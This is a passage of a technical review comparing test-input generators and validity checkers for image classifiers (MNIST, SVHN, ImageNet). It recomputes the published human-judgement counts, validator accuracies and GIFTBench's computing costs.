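Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. All the digits started as 5s and all the ImageNet photographs as pizzas. Riccio and Tonella did not use DeepJanus on ImageNet because they found no good way to represent complex photographs as drawings. SINVAD had no generative model for ImageNet, so they used BigGAN, which Feature Perturbations also uses.

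Two people judged each image. For digits, they could choose any of the ten classes or say that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet, the four options were pizza, the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object and no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people gave it a class, counted it as invalid if neither did, and discarded it if only one did. The label-preserving share is the share of valid images that people still assigned to the seed's class.

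| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label preserved | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label preserved | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

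Discarding the disagreements makes these percentages look better than they are. On SVHN the two assessors disagreed about 24% to 32% of each tool's images, and on ImageNet about half of SINVAD's. An image that one person in two cannot identify hardly meets the definition of a valid input. The published counts also allow a stricter calculation, the number of true misclassifications that people confirmed among all the images a tool generated:

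| Generator | MNIST, of 100 | SVHN, of 100 | ImageNet, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| SINVAD | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 | – |

The pixel-based tools do best on digits, as expected from the size of their changes. DeepXplore's validity on MNIST is lower partly because its lighting constraint turned some digits almost completely white or black.

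### House numbers that changed their digit

On SVHN, the assessors agreed on 74 of SINVAD's images and judged 67 of them valid, but only six of those 67 still showed a 5. Most of the others looked like real house numbers with a different digit, such as a 1, so the classifier may have been right about many of them. A tester who checked only whether the images were recognisable would have rated SINVAD highly.

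People saw a 5 in only half of DLFuzz's valid SVHN images, although DLFuzz changes images far less than SINVAD does. DLFuzz limits the size of each change, but many small changes may have added up. Some of the original 5s may also have been hard to read before the search began, at 32 × 32 pixels and often with a neighbouring digit in view. Riccio and Tonella did not have people rate the unaltered seeds, so we cannot tell how much each explanation contributed. But unreadable seeds cannot explain most of the cases where people no longer saw a 5 in SINVAD's images, because they saw one in only 9%, far below DLFuzz's 50%.

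The MNIST figures for SINVAD also need careful interpretation, because the agreement rule considers only whether each person chose a class, not which one. An image that one person calls a 5 and the other a 6 apparently counts as valid. The original SINVAD searches for images near the decision boundary, and people in the study by Kang and colleagues found such images confusing. The 42% of its valid MNIST images that did not keep their label may therefore include both images that clearly show a different digit and ambiguous shapes.

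### Feature Perturbations and its developers' 80%

Dunn and colleagues relied on an estimate that about 80% of their tests keep the seed's label. The independent assessors found that 54% did on MNIST, 46% on SVHN and 100% on ImageNet, so the estimate was too high for the two digit datasets and too low for the ImageNet pizza images.

The difference between datasets makes sense. A 5 is a stroke or two away from a 3, a 6 or a 9, and the digit classifiers are very accurate. A search that moves freely among realistic digits therefore often has to change the digit before the prediction changes. A pizza looks very different from most of the other 999 classes, and the ImageNet classifier, VGG16, makes many more mistakes to begin with, so it can misclassify an image that a person still clearly sees as a pizza.

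The perfect score is based on only 20 images, all of pizza. If only 86% of such tests preserved their label, all 20 would still do so about one time in twenty. Pizza may also be an unusually easy class, and the result is weak evidence about classes that people confuse, such as wolves and huskies. The digit results have the same limitation, since a 5 may be easier to turn into something else than a 0 is.

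### Rebuilding an image to check its validity

Paying two people per image is expensive, and Riccio and Tonella also wanted to know whether a program could have given the same verdicts. They tested two validators based on VAEs, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a VAE on the classifier's own training images and then measure how well it rebuilds a new image. With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, a simple version of the reconstruction error is

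$$e(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|_2^2.$$

The validator rejects the image if this error exceeds a threshold.

The validators differ mainly in how they set that threshold. SelfOracle, which Tonella had earlier developed with other colleagues for self-driving cars, needs only the training images. It fits a Gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors and sets the threshold to wrongly reject a chosen share of such images, which Riccio and Tonella set at one in 10,000. DAIV, which Dola and colleagues applied to DeepXplore and DLFuzz, needs a second dataset of images clearly unlike the training images to set its threshold.

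Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images and call this a good match. Adding up their published counts gives a less favourable picture:

| Dataset | Invalid images that DAIV rejected | Invalid images that SelfOracle rejected | Valid images that DAIV rejected | Valid images that SelfOracle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 138 of 459 | 60 of 459 |
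| SVHN | 40 of 70 | 29 of 70 | 78 of 296 | 47 of 296 |
| ImageNet | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

On MNIST, both validators accepted every invalid image and rejected some valid ones. On ImageNet, they accepted every image. Their results look better on SVHN, but all 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were images from DeepJanus, which draws house numbers in black and white. SelfOracle rejected all but one of the DeepJanus images, whether or not people could read them.

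The wrongly rejected digits mostly come from DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which can brighten the background. MNIST backgrounds are completely black, so the VAE has learned to reconstruct them as black. If a tool raises 600 background pixels by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a reader hardly notices the change. But if the VAE returns those pixels as black, the squared error grows by 600 × 0.1² = 6, as much as if six pixels were completely wrong.

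People recognised all 99 of the DLFuzz MNIST images on which assessors agreed, but DAIV rejected 59 of them, while SelfOracle rejected none. This may be because DAIV also estimates a spread for each pixel. Where a pixel is black in every training image, the spread is tiny, so DAIV assigns even a faint grey a very low probability.

### Why a VAE accepts a meaningless photograph

Both validators made the opposite mistake on ImageNet, where they accepted some SINVAD images that were incoherent patches in which people saw no object. Riccio and Tonella explain that to rebuild more than a million varied photographs, a VAE has to learn edges, textures and patches of colour that occur almost everywhere, and it can then assemble nearly any picture from these parts. The reconstruction error adds up mistakes pixel by pixel and doesn't measure whether the patches form an object, so placing a patch of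 fur next to a patch of brick adds no error as long as the VAE can rebuild both.

Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities' faces as DAIV's foreign dataset, following the advice to pick pictures from different categories. The VAE reconstructed many of the faces well too, so the reconstruction errors for the two datasets overlapped and no threshold separated them.

Dola and colleagues used only MNIST and SVHN to avoid a related problem, in which a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles can give higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which it has never seen, than to images of animals and vehicles. On the datasets they chose, their VAE made few mistakes in telling digits from clothing, but a generator seldom turns a digit into clothing. The images that need checking are damaged digits, and the VAE's accuracy on clothing turned out to be a poor predictor of its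 accuracy on those.

### Distances between features, and language models

A validator can also compare images by the features that a neural network extracts from them, which usually respond less to faint noise than raw pixels do. DeepSVDD trains a network $\phi$ to place the features of the training images close to a centre $c$. It accepts a new image if

$$\|\phi(x) - c\|_2 \leq R,$$

where $R$ is the radius of a sphere around most of the training images. A related method, DeepKNN, measures the distance to one of the nearest training images instead, for example the fiftieth.

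The single sphere suits a dataset of fairly similar images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with very different pictures, so their features form many separate clusters. Suppose there were only two clusters, pizzas and dogs, far apart. A sphere around both would be centred in the empty space between them, where a mixture of pizza and dog might land. A sphere large enough to include the real pizzas and dogs would also accept that mixture, and shrinking it would reject real images of both.

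A third approach is to use a multimodal language model, which takes both text and images as input. The tester describes what counts as valid, for instance any recognisable handwritten digit, and asks the model whether the attached image is valid. This requires no training and can in principle take account of meaning. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues tried it in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026) with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and LLaVA. They gave the models no examples because, in preliminary trials, the models tended to repeat the examples' labels whatever the image showed.

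GPT-5.1 agreed with people most often of the three, but its performance was uneven. It accepted only 26% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, although people had accepted all of them. Maryam and colleagues suspect that such small, artificial-looking pictures are rare in the models' training data. Newer models or different instructions might give better results.

### Learning validity from human labels

Maryam and colleagues propose DeepNaqqal, a tool that learns directly from people's judgements of validity. They took the images and labels from Riccio and Tonella's study and, with 96 new assessors, enlarged the ImageNet part to 480 images, 120 from each of four generators. The validator is a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer that returns "valid" or "invalid". Training changes only the new layers. The older layers keep the features they learned from photographs, so a few hundred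 labelled images are enough.

Invalid images are scarce, so the network could learn to ignore them. DeepNaqqal therefore expands every small group, such as invalid images from DeepXplore, to a chosen minimum size. It makes slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies and keeps only those that the classifier under test still gets wrong. Maryam and colleagues trained on 70% of the images, tested on the rest, and repeated this seven times. The last row of the table shows the score of a program that accepts every image, calculated from the counts in the original study.

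| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 |
| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 |
| Accepting every image | 0.960 | 0.809 | not published |

DeepNaqqal ranks first on all three datasets. The best alternative is SelfOracle on MNIST (0.834), DeepSVDD on SVHN (0.792) and DAIV on ImageNet (0.947). Maryam and colleagues emphasise its lead of more than 14 percentage points on MNIST.

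### How much of the accuracy comes from the valid images

The last row shows the result for a program that accepts everything. DeepNaqqal beat that program by only two points on MNIST and five on SVHN, and every rival did worse than the program on both datasets.

DeepNaqqal's advantage over accepting every image as valid amounts to only a few images. The MNIST set has 478 images, of which 19 are invalid, so a 30% test portion holds about 143 images, six of them invalid. Accepting every image gives six errors, while DeepNaqqal averaged about three. On SVHN, accepting every image gives about 21 errors, and DeepNaqqal averaged about 16.

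Maryam and colleagues do not report the share of valid images in the enlarged ImageNet set. In the original study, DAIV accepted every ImageNet image. If it also accepted nearly every image in the enlarged set, its accuracy of 0.947 is roughly the share of valid images, and DeepNaqqal is between one and two percentage points more accurate than a validator that accepts everything.

The same pattern appears in a study that predates DeepNaqqal. In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Keung and colleagues compared DAIV, DeepSVDD, DeepKNN and PixelCNN++ with the judgement of four volunteers. On MNIST, the validators' average accuracy ranged from 49% to 72%. The volunteers accepted 84% of the images, so accepting every image would have been more accurate than using any of the validators. On dashboard-camera images, accepting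 everything would have scored 75%, and only DeepSVDD did better, at 77%.

Zhang and colleagues' volunteers also considered only 52% of SINVAD's MNIST images valid, compared with 100% in the study by Riccio and Tonella. Zhang and colleagues started from 100 random digits instead of 5s and used a different classifier, and they describe the images as excessively blurred. The validity of a tool's images evidently depends a good deal on the seeds, the classifier and the people judging them.

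A measure that gives equal weight to valid and invalid images would show more clearly what a validator adds. Balanced accuracy is one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of valid images accepted} + \text{share of invalid images rejected}).$$

A validator that accepts every image always scores 0.5 by this measure. SelfOracle scores 0.43 on Riccio and Tonella's MNIST images because it accepted 87% of the valid ones and rejected none of the invalid ones.

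### Images from a generator the validator has not seen

A developer of a new generator has no labelled images from it yet. Maryam and colleagues simulated this by training DeepNaqqal on all the generators except one and testing it on the one left out.

| Generator left out | MNIST: DeepNaqqal | MNIST: accepting all | SVHN: DeepNaqqal | SVHN: accepting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 0.843 | 0.806 | 0.868 | 0.765 |
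| DLFuzz | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| SINVAD | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.905 |
| Feature Perturbations | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.817 | 0.813 |
| DeepJanus | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.737 | 0.605 |
| Average | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.819 | 0.810 |

On average, DeepNaqqal's verdicts on an unfamiliar generator are hardly more accurate than accepting every image. It helps when many images are invalid, as with DeepXplore and with DeepJanus on SVHN. When nearly all are valid, it mostly adds false alarms. On ImageNet, it averaged 0.929 and DAIV 0.939, a difference that was not statistically significant. DeepNaqqal, DAIV and LLaVA all scored 0.773 on SINVAD's ImageNet images. The most likely explanation is that all three accepted every image and 77.3% were valid.

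A validator is much more accurate when it is trained on labeled images from the generator in use. When Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on 70% of DeepJanus's SVHN images, about 53 images before copies were added, its accuracy on the rest was 0.944, compared with 0.737 for the version trained on the other four generators. For DeepXplore on MNIST, accuracy rose from 0.843 to 0.980. If a generator produces many invalid images, it therefore makes sense to have people label a few dozen of its images first, and a validator trained on other tools is unlikely to be a good substitute.

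### A valid image may still have the wrong label

All of these validators take only the generated image as input, not its seed, so a 5 that has become a clean 1 passes, as it should under the definition of validity.

How much this omission matters depends on the generator. A perfect validator, one that always agrees with people, would remove the seven invalid images from SINVAD's 74 agreed SVHN images and keep 67, of which six are true misclassifications. The share of useful tests would rise from 8% to 9%. For Feature Perturbations on MNIST, it would rise from 53% to 54%. The increase would be much larger for DeepXplore on SVHN, from 60% to 79%, because that tool more often destroys a digit than turns it into another one.

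Better validators would therefore barely help the generators that most need help, at least on digits. Riccio and Tonella recommend building a separate mechanism for label preservation into the tools. A multimodal language model might serve this purpose if prompted to identify the digit in an image, instead of judging whether the image shows one. The model would then act as a second classifier, and its mistakes would count as failures of the classifier under test, as in differential testing. Maryam and colleagues tested only judgments of validity, so their experiments do not show how well this would work.

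### Filtering afterwards or constraining the search

A validator can discard invalid images after they are generated, or it can help the search avoid them from the start. If a filter accepts a share $a$ of the images, the generator must make $1/a$ images on average for each one accepted. That is 1.25 images at an acceptance rate of 80%, which few testers would mind, but 50 images at a rate of 2%.

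Adding the validator's score to the objective, as Dola and colleagues did, avoids much of this waste but slows each step of the search. It helped most on LeNet-1, where plain DeepXplore with a filter had produced only one accepted test. But with one of the SVHN classifiers, the plain search took 5.4 minutes per accepted test and the constrained search took 5.7. The constraint saves a lot of time when the filter rejects nearly everything, but may save none otherwise.

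But a filter may reject nearly everything because it mistakes valid images for invalid ones. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people considered valid. Some of the time that Dola and colleagues saved on MNIST probably came from avoiding digits that a person would have accepted.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea with human judges. For each pixel-based tool, they added the score of the validator that had agreed best with people in their first experiment, then generated new tests from the same 100 seeds. The share of tests that people accepted rose by two or three percentage points (only two or three images) in three of four MNIST settings and did not change in the fourth. On the driving images, the share rose from 75% to 85% with the lighting constraint and stayed at 100% in the other three settings. There was often little room for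 improvement.

One of their MNIST settings also shows a risk of optimising for a validator's score. When they added DeepKNN's distance to the objective for DeepXplore's occlusion constraint, the share of images that DeepKNN accepted rose from 81% to 100%, which the method guarantees because it keeps only accepted images. The share that people accepted rose from 96% to 98%, and the share that DeepSVDD accepted fell from 32% to 30%. A filter is applied only to images that the search produces anyway, but a search that maximises the validator's score can also find images that the validator wrongly accepts, so people or a different validator have to judge the result.

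Adding a score to the objective also works only with gradient-based search, while a filter works with any generator, including SINVAD.

Feature Perturbations uses a simpler constraint that needs no validator. It keeps the generative model's activations within the range seen in training, which SINVAD does not do. When both tools used BigGAN to generate pizza images, people accepted all 20 from Feature Perturbations. They agreed on ten of the SINVAD images and accepted only six of those. Riccio and Tonella think the missing constraint probably explains SINVAD's poor results on ImageNet and its lost labels on SVHN. The two tools also search in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the constraint's effect.

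Riccio and Tonella also suggest using the methods in sequence. A generative model would make new images, a filter would remove the invalid ones, and a tool like DLFuzz would use the rest as seeds for tiny pixel changes. This would test the classifier on images outside its original dataset, with less risk that the last step makes a label wrong. Someone would still have to confirm each new seed's class, and the tests would find only failures that tiny pixel changes can reveal.

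### Asking people only about the doubtful images

If no validator can replace people, it may still be able to reduce the number of images they have to inspect. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, use active learning, in which people label a few images at a time and a program learns from the answers. Their tool, HiL-TV, works on pairs of an original image and its altered version. For each pair it calculates 13 measures of how the two differ, some from the pixels and some from the features of trained networks. It then proceeds as follows:

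1. People label a first share of the pairs, and a simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns to predict validity from the 13 measures.
2. The classifier labels every remaining pair for which its confidence reaches a chosen threshold.
3. People label a small random batch of the pairs that are left.
4. The classifier trains again on everything labelled so far, and the process returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.

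Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on photographs of power-grid equipment from South Korea. A company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to the photographs to find out whether its defect-detection system would work in Canada. People considered 54% of the 6,493 altered images valid. Ghobari and colleagues also tested HiL-TV on 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 pictures, which crowd workers had sorted into cars and other things after seeing each for at most 200 milliseconds.

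| Dataset | Accuracy over all pairs | Share that people label |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% |

These accuracies include the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct. On the power-grid images, where the overall accuracy was 96%, the program's own verdicts were right about 95% of the time. That result owes little to a high share of valid images, because if people had labelled a random 19.5% of the pairs, the same share as here, and accepted the rest as valid, the accuracy would have been about 63%. HiL-TV saves much less work on CIFAR-10, where 81% of the pairs are valid and labelling a random 48.8% and accepting the rest would already give about 90%.

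In the experiment, Ghobari and colleagues answered the program's questions from stored labels instead of asking people, so the results don't reflect human fatigue or disagreement. Before the experiment, they had also removed about 13% of the power-grid images because two human labellers disagreed about them. A company using the tool would have to handle such images too, and the program would probably need human help with them most often.

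In the same data, the VAE's reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.02 with the human verdicts on the power-grid images, while a similarity measure based on a trained network's features reached 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues attribute the VAE's failure mainly to using the same network design for both datasets without adjusting it. A tester without the time or knowledge to adjust the design would have the same problem.

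HiL-TV compares each image with its original, so it can check whether the label has been preserved, which DAIV and DeepNaqqal cannot do. On CIFAR-10, a pair counted as valid if people gave both images the same label. For the power grid, the company's experts accepted an altered image only if a cracked insulator was still cracked and an intact one still intact. Comparing with the original works well for added snow, which leaves the objects where they were. If a generator moves a dog across the picture, most of the 13 measures change but the label does not, and nobody has yet tested whether HiL-TV could learn to accept such a change.

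## GIFTBench: one search algorithm with three kinds of image generator

SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use different generative models and search them differently, so when one gets better results it is hard to say why. In a study presented at a software testing conference in April 2025, Maryam and colleagues used the same genetic algorithm to search a VAE, a GAN and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The program got its name later, in *GIFTbench*, published in May 2026, where Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues describe it as a finished tool with a browser interface and trained models included.

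### How the search works

A seed here is a latent vector together with the class its image should show. The fitness of an image $x$ is

$$fitness(x) = \sigma_{expected}(x) - \max_{i \neq expected} \sigma_i(x),$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's softmax score for class $i$. DeepHyperion uses the same measure, and a negative value again means a misclassification.

The program changes a latent vector by adding random noise to every number in it:

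$$z_{mut} = z_{orig} + \delta\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)^d,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $\delta$ is the perturbation step. The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate the seed's image, and discard the seed if the classifier doesn't predict the expected class.
2. Make 25 noisy copies of the seed vector.
3. Turn all 25 into images and calculate their fitness. If any fitness is negative, return the image with the lowest one and stop.
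4. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness.
5. Fill the other 15 places with new vectors. Each takes its first part from one of the ten and the rest from another, and then gets some noise. Clip its numbers to the range seen in the generative model's training.
6. Repeat from step 3, for at most 250 iterations.

The step $\delta$ doubles whenever the best fitness has not changed since the previous iteration, and otherwise returns to its starting value. If it starts at 0.01 and the best fitness in four successive iterations is 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.41, the step grows to 0.02 and then to 0.04 before the improvement resets it to 0.01. Doubling helps a stuck search, but even a tiny improvement triggers the reset, so a search with a very small starting step can progress slowly for a long time.

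The fitness function has no term for closeness to the seed. Only the clipping and the fact that the search stops at its first failure keep the image close to its seed. SINVAD instead keeps looking for smaller changes after its first failure.

### What stays the same and what doesn't

Maryam and colleagues ran the search on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy bear, treating the two classes as separate tasks. The classifiers' reported accuracy ranges from 99.5% on MNIST to 75% on ImageNet. Maryam and colleagues gave each generative model 100 seeds per task and ran the search once with a small starting step and once with a step ten times larger. To make the steps comparable across models, they measured the range of latent values over 1,000 seeds from each model and divided it by 10,000 for the small step and by 1,000 for the large one.

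The generators differ in more than model type. The VAE starts from a real test image, but its decoder receives no class label, whereas the GAN receives the class and Stable Diffusion receives a text prompt that names it. Stable Diffusion had also been trained on a huge collection of web images before Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it, whereas they trained the other models only on the classifier's training images.

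Another Stable Diffusion setting, the guidance scale, controls how closely an image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 during the search. The images in the search therefore follow the prompt more loosely than the seed's image did, and some may look different from it even before the noise has had much effect. This could partly explain why diffusion needed the fewest iterations on three of the five tasks.

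On a crowdsourcing platform, 364 people judged the misclassified images, two people per image, using Riccio and Tonella's validity rule. The percentages here are stricter than theirs because they are shares of all misclassified images, so disagreement between the two judges lowers them.

### From 100 seeds to true misclassifications

With the large step, nearly every usable seed led to a misclassification, so the differences arise before and after the search.

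| Task | Model | Correct at the start | Then misclassified | Valid | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
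| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

For pizza, the yield formula gives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{diffusion:}\quad & 100 \times 0.73 \times 1.00 \times 1.00 \times 0.86 = 63 \\
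\text{GAN:}\quad & 100 \times 0.99 \times 1.00 \times 0.87 \times 0.51 = 44 \\
\text{VAE:}\quad & 100 \times 0.25 \times 1.00 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 15
\end{aligned}
$$

The three models lose images at different stages. The VAE loses three quarters of its seeds before the search begins, because the classifier doesn't recognise its reconstructions of real pizzas. The GAN produces excellent seeds, but after the search people no longer see a pizza in almost half of its valid images. Diffusion loses 27 seeds at the start and very few images after that. Counting only misclassifications would have favoured the GAN, which had 99 to diffusion's 73.

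The ranking reversed on MNIST, where the diffusion model produced 12 true misclassifications, the GAN 42 and the VAE 36. Fewer than half of the diffusion model's misclassified images were valid digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it had trouble adapting to small grey images because it had learned from colour pictures. No model did well on SVHN, where the best result was 15 true misclassifications from 100 seeds.

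These counts support the paper's main conclusion that simple models are enough for simple images and diffusion is better for complex ones, though the evidence on large photographs comes from only two classes. The text of the paper reports that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the published counts are 37 for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, a factor of about seven.

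In the study by Riccio and Tonella, people still saw a pizza in all 20 images that Feature Perturbations made with BigGAN. GIFTBench also used BigGAN for its pizza images, but only 44 of the 86 valid ones kept the label. The two studies used different classifiers (VGG16 in the earlier one, VGG19 in GIFTBench) and different searches. Feature Perturbations follows the gradient and changes activations inside the network, while GIFTBench adds random noise to the input vector. The choice of search may matter as much as the choice of generative model, but GIFTBench can't measure this because it uses the same search for every model.

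Maryam and colleagues didn't measure variety, so the 63 pizzas might have one cause or many. They show four pizzas that the classifier took for trifle, a layered dessert. They suggest that a pizza seen from above resembles cream and red berries, and they call this evidence of a systematic weakness. Their guess is plausible, and a developer could check it with real photographs, but four selected images can't show how common the mistake is.

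### What a larger step buys and costs

Each cell gives the number of true misclassifications from 100 seeds, first with the small step and then with the large one.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 → 36 | 5 → 42 | 6 → 12 |
| SVHN | 7 → 8 | 5 → 15 | 15 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 29 → 37 |
| Teddy bear | 9 → 9 | 23 → 23 | 39 → 46 |
| Pizza | 21 → 15 | 36 → 44 | 65 → 63 |

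The number rose in nine cases, fell in four and stayed the same in two. The big gains were on MNIST, where the small step usually failed to change the prediction within 250 iterations. With the GAN, for example, it succeeded for only 8 of 99 seeds.

The share of valid images rose in seven of the fifteen cases and fell in eight. For teddy bears, it rose from 79% to 100% with the VAE (only 14 images), from 74% to 84% with the GAN and from 92% to 94% with diffusion. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 53% to 31% with the VAE and from 46% to 32% with the GAN.

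Some of the drops may have little to do with the larger step damaging images. On CIFAR-10, the GAN's small-step search changed the prediction for 46 seeds and its large-step search for 69. Small changes had not worked on the additional 23, so they probably needed bigger ones, and their images lower the average. The teddy bears allow a fairer comparison because nearly every usable seed led to a misclassification with either step. The larger step did not reduce validity there, but it lowered the share of valid teddy bears that kept their label, from 82% to 64% for the VAE and from 37% to 32% for the GAN.

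Across all the experiments, the small step produced 715 misclassified images for people to inspect, of which 271 (38%) were true misclassifications. The large step produced 1,104, of which 363 (33%) were true misclassifications. Most of the difference comes from MNIST. On the other four tasks, the large step added 15 true misclassifications and 163 images to inspect.

The large step's more dependable benefit is speed. For pizza with diffusion, it cut the average number of iterations from 84 to 13, while the yield fell only from 65 to 63. A tester with a slow generative model should therefore probably start with the large step, and try the small one if people reject too many images, as they did with diffusion on SVHN.

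### Iterations and minutes

Maryam and colleagues measure efficiency in iterations, and they call diffusion the most efficient model on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. On MNIST with the large step, it needed an average of 27 iterations, compared with 63 for the VAE and 107 for the GAN. But each iteration involves 25 images, and a diffusion model takes far longer to make one. A rough estimate of the time per seed is

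$$\text{time} \approx \text{iterations} \times 25 \times \text{time per image}.$$

For pizza with the large step, this gives 12.53 × 25 × 1.946 seconds, or about ten minutes, for diffusion. The GAN takes 47.93 × 25 × 0.0207 seconds, about 25 seconds, and the VAE 2.60 × 25 × 0.0119 seconds, a little under one second. The same calculation for all five tasks gives:

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
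| MNIST | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 11 min |
| SVHN | 2.7 s | 1.7 s | 7 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 s | 1.1 s | 11 min |
| Teddy bear | 0.4 s | 14 s | 5 min |
| Pizza | 0.8 s | 25 s | 10 min |

So on MNIST, the model with the fewest iterations is also the slowest by a factor of several hundred. With the small step, the diffusion model would take more than an hour to process one pizza seed. The table of times per image in the GIFTbench paper shows that diffusion is at least 94 times slower than the alternatives on ImageNet, and by a larger factor on the other datasets, although the paper describes it as up to ten times slower.

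These are estimates from published averages, not measured running times. They leave out the classifier's running time, which could easily double the VAE's figures but would hardly affect diffusion's. A program that stored the images of the ten surviving vectors, instead of generating them again, would save up to 40% in each iteration after the first.

Weissl and colleagues later ran the diffusion version of GIFTbench on three other ImageNet classifiers, as a baseline for their own tool, HyNeA. On average, a test took 282 to 700 images and 190 to 213 seconds, depending on the classifier. The pizza estimate above was ten minutes for a similar number of images, 313. Their tests were faster because each image took only 0.3 to 0.7 seconds with their equipment and settings. On a harder task, changing a classifier's prediction about a facial attribute such as a goatee, GIFTbench succeeded in only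 47% of attempts and took 20 minutes on average.

Part of the computing time comes from the search rather than the diffusion model. HyNeA follows gradients back through the diffusion model instead of trying random changes. It needed only 17 to 25 images per ImageNet test, but each test took 64 to 98 seconds because each gradient calculation is slow.

Weissl and colleagues also had people judge GIFTbench's images. They found that 46% still showed the intended class, compared with 86% of misclassified pizzas and 53% of teddy bears in the 2025 study. But their 20 raters saw only four GIFTbench images in total, two pizzas and two teddy bears, so the lower figure is weak evidence of a real difference.

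### Is the slower model worth it?

For pizza, the diffusion model searches from 73 seeds for about ten minutes each and yields 63 true misclassifications, so each one takes almost 12 minutes of computing. The GAN takes just under a minute for each. However, people have to inspect 2.3 of the GAN's images per true misclassification, compared with 1.2 of the diffusion model's.

If two people spend ten seconds each on every image, diffusion saves about 22 seconds of human time per true misclassification but uses 650 more seconds of computing. That is worthwhile if an hour of a person's time costs more than 30 hours on the graphics card. With the faster times that Weissl and colleagues measured, the threshold would be lower. On MNIST this calculation is unnecessary, because diffusion is slower and produces a larger share of useless images.

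Training adds to the bill, and not always in the order one might expect:

| Dataset | VAE | GAN | Diffusion (fine-tuning only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 min | 9 min | 6.8 h |
| SVHN | 1.6 h | 1.4 h | 9.5 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h | 7.5 h | 6.0 h |
| ImageNet | 42 h | 15 days | 30 min |

Diffusion appears to need the least training time on ImageNet because someone else had already trained the original model, and because Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it on only two classes, separately. If each of the 1,000 classes took another 30 minutes, the total would be about 21 days, longer than for BigGAN, which covers all the classes at once. This matters for testing the whole classifier rather than a few classes, unless the model works well enough without fine-tuning.

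GIFTBench comes with trained models, so testers need to train new ones only when they add a dataset. They can upload their own classifier as a single file if it takes the same kind of images, which saves them from adapting the tool's code. Mzoughi and colleagues compared four other test generators in 2025 and report that several were built for older, simpler networks and that switching datasets meant editing many files of code. They had to rewrite parts of DeepHunter's method for recording neuron activity before it worked on a newer network.

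### Four generators without human judges

Mzoughi and colleagues chose two tools that change pixels, DeepHunter and DeepFault, and two that use generative models, AdvGAN and SINVAD. DeepHunter mutates images by changing pixels, brightness or geometry, and uses coverage to decide which ones to mutate further. DeepFault looks for suspicious neurons, which tend to be active when the classifier is wrong, and changes pixels to activate them more strongly. AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce a pattern that causes an error when added to an image.

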